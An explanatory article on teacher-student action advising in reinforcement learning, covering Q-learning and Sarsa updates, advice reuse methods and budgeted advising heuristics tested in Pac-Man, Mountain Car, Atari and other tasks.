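# Trained reinforcement learning agents as teachers of other agents

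## Reinforcement learning, and how one trained agent can advise another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. This usually takes many attempts, and most of the early ones are bad. An agent that has already learned the task (the teacher) can shorten the process by telling a beginner (the student) what to do in some situations. The general term for this is inter-agent teaching. *Agents Teaching Agents* (Da Silva, Warnell and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, defines it as giving agents the ability to respond to instructions from others.

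### How an agent learns alone

At each step the agent observes the state *s* of its environment and chooses an action *a*. The environment moves to a new state *s′* and returns a reward *r*, a single number. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) uses a version of Pac-Man for its experiments on teaching. The state includes the positions of Pac-Man, the four ghosts and the remaining food. The actions are up, down, left and right, though walls block some of them in most places. A food pellet is worth 10 points and a power pellet 50. A power pellet also makes the ghosts edible for a short time, and eating a ghost earns 200 points. An episode here is one game, which ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man or after 2,000 steps.

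The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Good policies are hard to find because rewards come late. For example, a detour towards a power pellet may earn nothing for ten moves and then several hundred points. Many algorithms handle the delay by learning Q-values. The Q-value *Q(s, a)* is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. Once the estimates are accurate, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value.

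The agent's Q-value estimates are inaccurate at first, and an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never try a better one, so it has to explore. The usual method is ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Torrey and Taylor set ε to 0.05.

After each step the agent corrects its estimate for the action it has just taken. In Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, the correction is

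$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards relative to immediate ones. Both are between 0 and 1. The term with "max" is the highest Q-value among the actions *a′* available in the new state. The large bracket is the error, which equals the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the old estimate.

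Sarsa, the other standard rule, differs in one term:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here *a′* is the action that the agent actually takes next, whether or not it is the best one. (Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action.) Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 10, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The best action in the new state has a Q-value of 20, but the agent explores and takes one with a Q-value of 2. Q-learning moves the estimate towards 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so it rises from 5 to 7.3. Sarsa moves it towards 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, so it rises only to 5.68. Q-learning estimates what an action is worth if the agent behaves greedily from then on, while Sarsa estimates what it is worth given how the agent actually behaves, including its random moves.

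In a small task, the Q-values fit in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Pac-Man has far too many states for a table, so Torrey and Taylor described each situation with a few features, such as the distance to the nearest pellet after a given move, and computed the Q-value as a weighted sum of them. The agent learns by adjusting the weights, so a single correction changes the estimates for many similar states. Larger systems use neural networks to estimate the Q-values.

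### A frozen teacher and a beginner

The teacher has finished training, and its policy π stays fixed. The student, a second agent, starts the same task with untrained Q-values. At every step the teacher observes the student's state and the action the student takes, and in some states it tells the student which action it would take, π(*s*). This message is called action advice. Torrey and Taylor limited the teacher to a fixed number *n* of these messages, called the advice budget. In Pac-Man, *n* was 1,000, about half the number of moves in one well-played game, and the student went on to train for hundreds of games.

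When the teacher gives advice, the student takes the advised action, receives a reward and a new state from the environment, and updates its own Q-value by its own rule. Neither of the two rules above has a term for who chose the action, so advice affects which experiences the student has but not how it learns from them. If the advised action turns out badly, the student lowers its estimate for that action, as it would after a bad random one.

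The teacher sends the student only the name of an action. The student has no access to the teacher's weights, Q-values or record of past games, and the teacher can't see the student's internals. Torrey and Taylor chose these limits because they eventually wanted agents to teach humans, for example in a game whose tutorial comes from an agent that has mastered it, and nobody can copy weights into a human player. They also wanted agents from different companies to be able to teach each other without much re-engineering.

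The arrangement requires, in their words, "only a common action set". In their second test task, Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb a hill. It can accelerate left, accelerate right, or coast. Some of their agents described the car's position and speed with 1,024 features and others with 2,048. An agent with 2,048 features can't use a list of weights for 1,024 different ones, but it can follow advice to accelerate left because both agents share that action.

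These experiments also rely on two unstated conditions. The teacher must be able to represent the student's situation as a state that its own policy can use. Both agents must also be trying to maximize the same reward, since otherwise the teacher's best action is chosen for a different problem.

Agents could share more than advice, and *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2003) considers the alternatives before choosing advice. Sharing internal parameters requires agents with similar internal structures. Sharing whole episodes can take a lot of communication, and if all agents share everything, they effectively become one learner and may all follow the same path through the search space. Advice avoids most of these problems because it contains so little information, but the student must still learn for itself why the advised action was good and how far the lesson extends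 to other states.

Torrey and Taylor limited the number of messages mainly because human students have limited patience and attention. Some settings also restrict communication between agents, and they thought that too much advice could hinder a student that differs a lot from its teacher. A limited budget also means the teacher has to choose when to give advice.

Advising is easy to confuse with two related methods. In transfer between tasks, an agent uses what it learned on one task to get started on a different one, whereas advice passes between two agents that face the same task. *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castagna, 2025) distinguishes these as task-to-task and agent-to-agent transfer. In imitation of recorded demonstrations, the student learns to reproduce the actions in a fixed set of examples, whereas an advised student gets help during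 practice, in states it has reached itself, and goes on learning from reward. Distillation, which trains a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs, is closely related to imitation.

### Where the idea came from

The first teachers in this line of work were people. *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1991) proposed teaching as one of three ways to speed up slow reinforcement learning algorithms, and *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) described the method and its results at length. The agent had to collect 15 pieces of food in a 25-by-25 grid while avoiding four enemies and keeping its energy up. Lin controlled the agent for two games, collected all the food in both, and recorded every state, action and reward. The agent then replayed these "taught lessons" along with its own experiences,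 using its ordinary learning rule to learn from both.

Lin distinguished this from mimicry. A student that only copies needs examples covering most of the situations it will meet, needs the teacher again whenever something new comes up, and cannot learn the best policy unless the teacher is an expert. Lin's agents estimated the value of the demonstrated actions from the rewards that followed, so they could learn from poor demonstrations as well as good ones.

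The gains depended on how hard the task was. The lessons made a negligible difference in an easier version, where the agent could apply what it had learned about moving north to the other three directions. In a harder version without that shortcut, they noticeably sped up learning, though final performance was about the same. The most striking case was a robot that had to dock with a battery charger by driving into it. Without demonstrations, it soon learned to avoid obstacles, which kept it from touching the charger, so it never learned to dock. After one demonstration it could learn the task, and after four it learned quickly.

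In Jeffery Clouse's work, a program took over the teacher's role. According to Torrey and Taylor, the student in his University of Massachusetts Amherst dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), asked for advice whenever its confidence in a state was low. Nunes and Oliveira, citing a related paper by Clouse from the same year, describe the teacher as an automatic expert that reduced the agent's exploration time by giving it actions to perform. This is already close to the modern arrangement, except that the student decided when to ask for help.

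Nunes and Oliveira used no expert teacher. Four agents, each with a different learning method, controlled the traffic lights at four separate crossings while all of them were still learning. When an agent's current results fell well below the best score that another had announced (usually below 80% of it), it sent that agent a description of its traffic and got back a recommended share of green time. Most of the agents then trained their neural networks to output the recommended answer. Advice therefore works rather differently here than in Torrey and Taylor's experiments, because the agent learns to copy it and the reward no longer judges it at the moment of learning.

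The results were preliminary, from 30 trials under varying conditions. Agents typically approached the best agent's performance much faster with advice than without it, but clearly better final results were less common than expected. Some agents scored well because they had been lucky enough never to meet heavy traffic. They gained a reputation as experts and then gave harmful advice about heavy traffic, a failure that an expert teacher would be less prone to.

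Torrey and Taylor combined the remaining elements in 2013, using a teacher that had finished its own reinforcement learning and decided when to use its small allowance of advice. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014) extended the framework in a journal article, *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*. In the same year, a University of Hamburg group applied a similar arrangement to household robotics. In *Improving reinforcement learning with interactive feedback and affordances*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2014) trained one agent on a domestic task by reinforcement learning and had it pass selected knowledge to a second agent as instructions. They also gave the learner affordances, or knowledge of which actions an object allows, so that it could skip impossible actions. Skipping these actions made learning significantly faster both with and without a teacher,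 so the combined system's improvement may not be due entirely to the teacher.

### Measuring whether the teaching helped

The basic record of an experiment is the learning curve, a plot of the student's score against the amount of training. Torrey and Taylor paused training every few episodes and ran at least 30 test episodes with learning, exploration and advice switched off. With advice on, a student that followed a good teacher would score well even if it had learned nothing. They averaged each curve over at least 30 independent runs because students vary a lot by chance.

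Researchers use such a curve to measure three things. The first is early performance, the student's average score over the first stretch of training. That stretch has no standard length, so the score means little unless the experimenter states the length used. Early performance matters most where early failures are expensive, as with a physical robot.

The area under the learning curve adds up the scores over all of training, so it is larger when a student learns faster or finishes with higher scores. Torrey and Taylor used it as their main measure and called a difference significant when a t-test on the areas gave at least 95% confidence. The area depends on when the experiment stops. If a taught student scores 500 points more than an untaught one in each of the first 100 episodes and the same after that, its average lead is 250 points over 200 episodes but 50 points over 1,000.

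Asymptotic performance is the level at which the score settles after long training. Students can have the same asymptotic performance even when the areas under their learning curves differ widely. In Mountain Car, where an agent loses one point per step, untaught agents with the coarser description of the state reached an average score of about −150 in roughly 100 episodes, while those with the finer description took about 300.

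Torrey and Taylor did not expect teaching to change the student's final level of performance, and there is a theoretical reason to agree. Watkins proved, as Lin notes, that Q-learning with a table finds an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and a few weak conditions hold. A teacher can then only affect how soon the student finds it. When the student uses features instead of a table, those features tend to limit its final performance. In Pac-Man, agents with one set of 16 features levelled off at about 2,600 points, while agents with a more carefully designed set of 7 levelled off at about 3,800.

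But the guarantee assumes endless exploration, and Lin's docking robot had stopped exploring widely enough. It had settled into a habit that kept it away from the one experience it needed, and a single demonstration enabled it to learn a task it otherwise failed to learn. A teacher can therefore raise a student's final performance if the student's own exploration would have stalled.

None of the three measures includes the teacher's own training. Leaving it out is reasonable when the teacher already exists, as when a game company has a skilled agent. If someone trains a teacher only to teach one student, the comparison should also include the teacher's training episodes, and the student's faster learning may not reduce the total number of episodes.

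## How advice enters the student's learning and how long it lasts

Advice changes how the student picks its next action, but not its update rule. The Q-learning student in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025) follows a typical rule. It takes the advised action if it has received advice and otherwise uses ε-greedy selection.

### A tip as a lucky exploratory move

Torrey and Taylor describe advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration". A trained teacher usually suggests a good move, which random exploration finds only occasionally.

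As an example, a student can move left or right in a corridor with two states, A and B, and a goal to the right of B. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other move earns 0. The learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. All Q-values start at 0, so the student initially has no reason to prefer either direction.

The student is in B and the teacher advises "right". The student goes right, reaches the goal and updates its estimate:

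$$Q(B,\text{right}) = 0 + 0.5\,(1 - 0) = 0.5$$

The student now prefers right in B without any help. In the next episode it starts in A, happens to go right, and arrives in B with a reward of 0. This time the teacher makes a mistake and advises "left", which still has a Q-value of 0. The two learning rules now give different values for the move from A:

$$\text{Q-learning: } Q(A,\text{right}) = 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 0) = 0.225$$

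$$\text{Sarsa: } Q(A,\text{right}) = 0 + 0.5\,(0 + 0.9 \times 0 - 0) = 0$$

Q-learning uses the action with the student's highest value estimate in B, which is still "right", while Sarsa uses the action the student takes there, which is the bad one. If the second tip had also been "right", both rules would have given 0.225.

The wrong tip does little lasting damage in either case. Going left takes the student back to A, and the Q-value of "left" in B rises to about 0.10 under Q-learning and stays at 0 under Sarsa. Both values are below 0.5, so the student goes right the next time it is in B without advice. The student has lost a few moves, and under Sarsa it has also learned nothing yet about A.

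The same difference may explain why Torrey and Taylor's Sarsa students gained more from advice than their Q-learning students, in both Pac-Man and Mountain Car. They think this is probably because Sarsa takes exploration into account more. With Sarsa, a good tip in B also improves the estimate for the move that led to B. The Pac-Man comparison is not clean, because they deliberately slowed the Q-learning student with a different setting. They also used versions of both rules that pass part of each correction back to earlier moves, so their students could learn about several states from a single tip.

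The starting Q-values also affect how soon the student repeats an advised action. Suppose they are all 2 instead of 0, which is optimistic because the student can never earn more than 1. After the correct tip in B, the Q-value of "right" falls from 2 to 1.5, while "left" is still at 2. The next time the student is in B, it therefore goes left, even though the advised move took it straight to the goal. That only lowers "left" to 1.9, so it goes left again. With optimistic values, an agent keeps trying whatever it has tried least, and it doesn't repeat the advised action until the Q-values of the alternatives have fallen far enough. With pessimistic values, a successful tip immediately gives the advised action the highest Q-value.

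Torrey and Taylor found that students benefited much more from advice when their starting values were pessimistic, and they used such values in all their reported experiments. The gains in those experiments therefore come from a favourable setting. Whether a starting value is optimistic depends on the task. In Mountain Car, where the student loses a point at every step, a starting value of zero is optimistic.

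### Bonuses, masks and added losses

A teacher's recommendation can also enter the student's learning through reward shaping, in which the student chooses its own action and gets a bonus if the choice matches the teacher's. Changing the reward is risky because the best policy under the shaped reward can differ from the best policy for the original task, as Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*.

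Suppose the student in the corridor earns a bonus of 0.5 whenever it follows the correct recommendation to go right. Walking from A to the goal is then worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85. But the student can also go right from A, step back, and repeat, collecting 0.5 on every second move. Doing this forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the best policy is now never to reach the goal. The known remedy is to design the bonuses so that they cancel out over any path that returns to its starting state. Using a bonus that eventually stops also removes the problem.

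Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, compared four ways of bringing a teacher's advice into the student's learning. They used CybORG, a simulated network that the agent defends against an attacker. Their teacher had trained for 100 episodes, and they trained each kind of student for 500 episodes in 10 separate runs. The students used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which adjusts action probabilities directly instead of choosing actions by Q-value.

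With reward shaping, the student earned a bonus of 2.5 for choosing the recommended action and 1.0 for choosing another action on the recommended computer. The bonuses stopped at episode 40 in one version and shrank gradually in another. Neither version learned noticeably faster than an untaught student, and all of them ended at a reward of about 60. One likely reason is that a bonus has no effect until the student happens to pick the recommended action.

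Action masking applies the teacher's advice before the student chooses an action. Tholl and colleagues multiplied the probability of every action the teacher had not recommended by a number between 0 and 1. They started at 0, so the student could take only recommended actions, and raised the number by 0.25 in each training interval until the mask had no effect. Of the four methods, this is the closest to ordinary action advice. Students started at a reward of about 50, dropped to about 40 as the mask faded, and then recovered, so much of the early reward came from the teacher's skill rather than the student's. When they removed the mask abruptly instead, performance dropped noticeably as the student began to act alone.

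The third route adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = \sigma L_{\text{PPO}} + (1-\sigma)\,\big(-\log \pi(a_T \mid s)\big)$$

Here π(*a_T* | *s*) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's action. The teacher's term is 2.3 when that probability is 0.1 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. Tholl and colleagues also added a term that encourages exploration. The weight σ rose from 0 to 1, so the student first copied the teacher and then learned from reward alone. It reached the teacher's level by about episode 20. An untaught student took until about episode 110 to reach that level and caught up completely by about episode 180.

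Tholl and colleagues ranked the added loss first and masking second. A teacher with only one student saves no episodes overall, because its own 100 episodes of training plus the student's 20 exceed the 110 the student would need alone. The added loss also differs from advice because it trains the student to copy the teacher's action whether or not that action earns any reward.

The fourth route gave the student the recommendation as an extra input and left it to work out what the input meant. This did not help. By episode 500, one version of the input had become the second most influential in the student's decision, but the student had not learned to follow it, and the recommended action was still not among its four most probable actions.

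### Why a single tip fades

In the corridor, one good tip was enough because the advised move succeeded at once and the learning rate was high. Conditions are less favorable in most tasks. Suppose that "right" in B reaches the goal only half the time and otherwise leaves the student where it is. If the one advised attempt fails, the Q-value of "right" stays at 0 and the student learns nothing from the tip. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, compare this to a football coach who tells a beginner how to shoot from a certain position. If the first shot misses, a beginner who then ignores the advice will try other options or wait for the coach to repeat it.

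A low learning rate has a similar effect. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks the rate was 0.001, so each update moved an estimate by a thousandth of the error. A student may need to repeat an advised action many times before its own Q-value for that action is the highest.

Students that use neural networks usually keep a memory of past moves and learn from each move several times, which helps a little. But the Atari students described below could store only 500,000 moves in a training run of 3 million, so the advised moves at the start dropped out after about a sixth of the run. Learning again from an old move is also different from making the move again in a new situation.

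### Storing tips and using them again

The simplest remedy is for the student to write down each tip with the state it applied to, and to follow it again when it returns to that state. It then has to decide when to stop, since a student that always obeys its notes can't become better than its teacher. Zhu and colleagues tested three rules:

- **QChange** reuses a tip as long as its last use raised the Q-value of the advised action by more than a set threshold.
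- **ReBudget** reuses each tip a fixed number of times.
- **Decay** reuses a tip with a probability that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a number ρ after every use. With ρ at 0.9 the probability drops below a half after 7 uses, and with 0.99 after 69.

They added each rule to an existing method in which students ask for advice less often as a state becomes familiar. In the first task, a version of the video game Mario, a teacher that had trained for 50,000 episodes advised one student. The other two tasks had no expert, and several learning agents advised each other. In Predator-Prey, four agents try to surround a fleeing prey on a grid. Half Field Offense is a simulated football game with three attackers and a goalkeeper. The table gives results at the end of training. The first three reuse rows show only the setting with the best final result, which makes those methods look somewhat better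 than they are.

| Method | Mario: reward | Predator-Prey: steps to catch the prey (lower is better) | Half Field Offense: attempts that end in a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 1,516 | 315 | 74.1% |
| Advice used once | 1,388 | 297 | 75.3% |
| QChange | 1,519 | 297 | 76.0% |
| ReBudget | 1,662 | 282 | 78.0% |
| Decay | 1,654 | 206 | 79.1% |
| Decay, slowest setting tested | 1,540 | 240 | 71.5% |

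In Mario, a student that used each piece of an expert's advice only once ended up worse than a student with no advice. The advised student led for about the first 12,000 episodes and then fell behind. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the student never mastered the advised actions because the game is partly random. When it reused the same kind of advice a few times, it did better than the unadvised student and asked for less advice.

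Reusing advice for too long hurt performance. In Mario, the slowest Decay setting had by far the best first episode, with a reward of 1,722 against −413 without advice, but it finished as one of the weaker reuse methods. In Half Field Offense, it did worse than no advice. These students mostly repeated the advice they had stored and had little chance to find anything better.

QChange gained the least, even though it checks whether a tip is working. The corridor example may explain why. Suppose the Q-learning student stores the wrong tip, "left" in B. Its first use raises the Q-value of "left" from 0 to about 0.10, because going left leads to A, which now has some value, so the tip passes the test. Each time the student goes right from A back to B and then left again, the value rises further, towards a limit of 0.405. The rule would never drop the tip with a threshold of 0, and would drop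 it after the sixth use with a threshold of 0.03, the highest that Zhu and colleagues tried in Mario. When an action's Q-value starts low, almost any action that leads somewhere useful will seem to improve. Meanwhile, a correct tip that fails once through bad luck can fail the test immediately.

The main danger of reusing advice in general is that the student repeats wrong advice too. Under ReBudget with a limit of 100, a student follows a wrong tip 100 more times than it would if it used advice only once. *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022) suggests that the harm from incorrect advice may be why earlier methods did not let agents keep advice. In the extreme case, a student that stores "left" for B and always obeys it never goes right from B again, so it never reaches the goal.

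Bignold and colleagues let all stored advice fade, whether right or wrong. They also considered having the student identify and discard wrong tips, but this requires a full solution to the task, and anyone who has one does not need a learning agent. The student always follows a new tip at once. After that, it follows the stored tip with a probability of 80%, which falls by 5% each episode, and otherwise uses ordinary ε-greedy selection. This gives correct tips time to shape the student's Q-values, and the student eventually stops following wrong ones.

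In tests with simulated advisers in Mountain Car, students that kept their advice performed substantially better and needed fewer tips than students that did not. Bignold and colleagues also tried advice in the form of rules, such as turning right whenever there is an obstacle on the left, in Mountain Car and a simulated car-driving task. Rules helped about as much as tips for single states but took far fewer interactions, because one rule covers many states. For the same reason, a wrong rule can do more harm than a wrong tip.

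### Learning a model of the teacher

A lookup table of advice only works if the student returns to exactly the same state, which hardly ever happens when it learns an Atari game from screen images. İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021), in *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the table with a second neural network that learns to predict what the teacher would advise. The student takes the teacher's advice on each of its first 10,000 moves, about 0.3% of its training, and then trains this network on that advice.

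The network produces an answer for any screen, even one unlike any the teacher advised on, so the student needs to know when to trust it. İlhan and colleagues ran the network 100 times on the same screen with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units on each run. The more the answers vary, the less likely the screen is to resemble those in the training data, so the student uses the network's advice only when the variance is below a threshold.

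The method has two more limits. The student reuses advice in only about half of its episodes, and only on moves where it would otherwise have explored at random. The second limit protects the student's own learning. If the student overestimates an action's value, it corrects the estimate by taking that action and receiving less reward than it predicted. Advice that always overrode its preferred action would prevent this correction.

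The 10,000 tips led to between 67,000 and 105,000 reuses, depending on the game. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, students ended at −2.8 without advice, 6.7 with advice used once and 13.4 with reuse. In the racing game Enduro, both advised groups had similar final scores, but students learned clearly faster with reuse. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, reuse added little to the initial advice. All these results are averages of only three runs.

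The network's advice matched the teacher's real choice 85% of the time in Freeway, 68% in Pong and 54% in Enduro. Reuse still helped in Enduro. The imitated advice replaced random moves, and advice that matches the teacher about half the time can easily be better than a random move.

This design uses up the whole advice budget at the start, even if the teacher keeps giving similar advice. In *Learning on a Budget via Teacher Imitation* (İlhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2021), the network's uncertainty also decides when to ask. If its uncertainty about a screen is high, the student asks the real teacher and adds the answer to the training data. If it is low, the student can follow the network without using any of the budget. İlhan and colleagues called the method Advice Imitation and Reuse (AIR).

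After each round of training, AIR also sets the threshold automatically, so that 90% of the tips the network reproduces correctly count as familiar. It no longer limits reuse to exploratory moves, so the student may follow the network on any familiar screen, in half of its episodes at first and in a tenth of them later. The other episodes let the student test its own preferences.

The students had 25,000 tips for 5 million moves. The table shows final scores in five games, averaged over three runs.

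| Game | No advice | Advice used once, at the start | Reuse on exploratory moves only | AIR | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 1,066 | 1,131 | 1,128 | 1,184 | 1,556 |
| Freeway | 32.0 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 28.8 |
| Pong | 1.0 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 12 |
| Q*bert | 3,155 | 2,278 | 2,435 | 3,814 | 3,705 |
| Seaquest | 4,496 | 6,538 | 8,054 | 8,614 | 8,178 |

Most of the improvement came from reusing advice more. In the game Q*bert, the longer reuse schedule alone raised the final score from about 2,360 to 3,760. Under AIR, the student followed imitated advice on roughly 5% to 18% of all moves, compared with 0.5% to 1.6% under the earlier method. Choosing more carefully when to ask for advice had a smaller effect, most visible in the game Seaquest.

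AIR asks for help when its model of the teacher is uncertain, even though the student might already know what to do. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022) describe a student that asks when it is uncertain itself. If it gets no answer, for example because the budget has run out, it may follow its model of the teacher, provided that model's uncertainty is low. Otherwise it acts on its own policy. To measure the student's uncertainty, they trained a copy of its network on the same data with dropout, because dropout in the student's own network could have harmed its learning.

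Across the same five games and 10 runs, the new method did not perform statistically significantly better than AIR. It spread its requests for advice more widely over training, but in Pong, the game where this was checked, the two methods ended up with about equally accurate models of the teacher. Both beat the methods without reuse for long stretches of training in several games. Who decides when to ask for advice seems to matter less than whether the student keeps using it.

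Reusing advice can lower a student's scores during training even when it raises the final score. In Q*bert, students that reused advice finished at about 3,500 to 3,650, well above the 2,680 of students without advice. But in the middle third of training they averaged between 610 and 660, while students without advice averaged about 1,710. Students without advice also had the higher average over the whole of training.

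### Spreading a tip to similar states

A student can also reuse a stored tip directly in states similar to the one it was given for, without a model of the whole policy. Nguyen, Cruz and Dazeley (2021), in *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments*, grouped similar states with the k-means algorithm and stored one tip per group. In Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, students whose adviser was right about 95% of the time converged about 100 episodes sooner if they reused tips this way. When the adviser was right less than half the time, students did worse than with no advice, whether or not they reused tips.

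The clusters were very coarse, with three for Cart-Pole and four for a robot navigation task with camera images. States that call for different actions can easily share a cluster, so advice that was correct when the teacher gave it can be wrong when the student reuses it in another state.

Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, replace the clusters with a learned measure of similarity. They train a neural network, the encoder, to predict the teacher's action from the last 16 states. They then discard the part that makes the prediction and keep the list of numbers that the network computes just before it, called a latent representation. Situations in which the teacher would act similarly get similar lists, even if the situations look different.

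During training, the student stores each tip with a latent representation of the situation in which it was given. When no new advice arrives, the student looks for stored situations whose similarity to the present one exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95 out of 1. It takes the five closest and combines their tips, by majority vote for discrete actions or by averaging for continuous ones such as forces. If the five tips differ too much, the student ignores them. The chance of reuse starts at 80%, as in Bignold and colleagues' method, but falls more slowly.

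Exact matching rarely lets a student reuse advice in such tasks. In Cart-Pole, a student that needed exactly the same state reused advice 18 times on average, one that grouped states with k-means about 6,000 times, and one that used an encoder about 28,000 times. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state consists of 105 numbers, exact matching never found a match. The k-means student reused advice more often than the encoder student there, but it had only two clusters, so it could apply nearly any advice in nearly any state.

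With an adviser that was always right and available half the time, the encoder gave the best early learning in Cart-Pole and Ant. It also helped considerably in a version of Ant that hides some of the robot's velocities, where a history of 16 states contains information that a single observation lacks. The comparison somewhat favors the encoder because it learns from recordings of the teacher's own play as well as from tips. Liang and Cruz acknowledge that part of the gain may come from this extra supervision. A student that can only receive a limited number of tips could not train such an encoder.

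The early gains did not always last. In a pendulum-balancing task with continuous forces, rewards declined later in training, probably because the averaged tips no longer suited what the student was doing. In Ant, lowering the similarity threshold increased the reuse of tips and sped up early progress, but then kept the student from settling on a good policy. When the adviser was right only 90% of the time, the encoder was as sensitive to the errors as the other methods. The encoder measures whether two states are alike, not whether the stored tip was good, so the student reuses wrong tips in similar states as readily as right ones.

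## When to give advice if the number of tips is limited

Storing and reusing tips lets a student get more benefit from them after the teacher has reached its limit. The teacher can also make its tips more useful by choosing when to give them, since the same number of tips can help a student a lot at some points and hardly at all at others.

### Reasons for rationing advice

Tips may be rationed because a human student has limited attention or a human teacher has limited time. If both agents are programs, the limit may be on communication, which includes the tips and also the student's reports of every state it reaches, since the teacher needs these to judge whether to step in. If the teacher is a powerful commercial language model, using it for every task costs too much, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When and What to Teach*.

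Torrey and Taylor's worry about too much advice has some support. *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (da Silva, Glatt and Costa, 2017) reports that Clouse had already concluded that too much advice can hamper the learner. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) imagine a teacher that can tell two states apart and a student that can't, because its features are simpler. If the teacher advises "left" in one state and "right" in the other, the student gets contradictory tips for what looks like a single state. It can follow each tip when it is given, but it can't learn a policy that agrees with both.

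### Four rules for the teacher

Torrey and Taylor thought that nobody could calculate the best moments for advice except in the simplest problems, so they tested four rules of thumb. All four follow the same steps in every state *s* that the student reaches:

1. If the number of remaining tips, *n*, is 0, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, check the rule's condition.
3. If the condition holds, advise π(*s*) and subtract 1 from *n*.

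The rules differ in the condition, and therefore in how much the teacher has to know about the student.

| Rule | Condition for giving a tip | What the teacher must know about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Early advising | None | Its current state |
| Importance advising | *I*(*s*) ≥ *t* | Its current state |
| Mistake correcting | *I*(*s*) ≥ *t*, and the action the student has announced is not π(*s*) | Its current state and its intended action |
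| Predictive advising | *I*(*s*) ≥ *t*, and the action the teacher predicts is not π(*s*) | Its current state and its past behaviour |

Here *t* is a threshold that the experimenter sets, and *I*(*s*) is the importance of the state:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's importance is the teacher's highest Q-value there minus its lowest. Suppose Pac-Man is in a quiet corridor, where the teacher values "left" at 1,500 and "right" at 1,480. The importance is 20, so the choice matters little. At a junction with a ghost close behind, the teacher values "up", towards a power pellet, at 1,700, "left" at 1,450 and "down", towards the ghost, at 1,300. The importance is 400. With a threshold of 200, the teacher gives no advice in the corridor and advises "up" at the junction.

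Clouse had used the same formula with the learner's own Q-values, as a rough measure of the learner's confidence. Torrey and Taylor argued that the formula works better as a measure of importance when the Q-values come from an agent that has finished learning.

The formula measures how much the student would lose by choosing the worst action, not how likely it is to choose badly. For example, a state whose four actions have Q-values of 500, 100, 100 and 100 has an importance of 400, and so does one with Q-values of 500, 500, 500 and 100. But a random move is a mistake three times out of four in the first state and only once in four in the second.

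Taylor and colleagues were concerned that the formula ignores all Q-values between the highest and lowest, so they tried replacing it with either the variance of the Q-values or their average distance from the mean. Both measures use every Q-value, but each still gives the two states above the same score (a variance of 30,000 and an average distance of 150). In Pac-Man, neither was significantly better than the original formula with a well-chosen threshold.

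In mistake correcting, the teacher also withholds a tip if the student is already about to take the right action, since the tip would change nothing. The student must announce every action in advance and wait for a possible correction. This adds communication between programs, and a human player could hardly be expected to do it in a fast game. Torrey and Taylor therefore treated mistake correcting as an upper bound for comparison with more practical rules.

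In predictive advising, the teacher predicts the student's next action instead of having the student announce it. After every episode, the teacher trains a new classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, on the action the student took in each state of that episode. Prediction is difficult because the student keeps changing as it learns and makes some of its moves at random. A wrong prediction can lead the teacher to waste a tip on a student that was about to act correctly, or to miss a chance to correct a mistake.

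### Results in Pac-Man, Mountain Car and StarCraft

In Torrey and Taylor's first experiments, the teacher and student used the same learning rule and features, and the teacher had 1,000 tips in Pac-Man and 100 in Mountain Car. Torrey and Taylor also paired agents with different features.

Mistake correcting did best in Pac-Man. For students with the simpler set of 16 features, predictive advising was about as good, importance advising came next, and early advising was last but clearly better than no advice. For students with the 7 more carefully designed features, predictive advising came second and importance advising third, while early advising made no significant difference.

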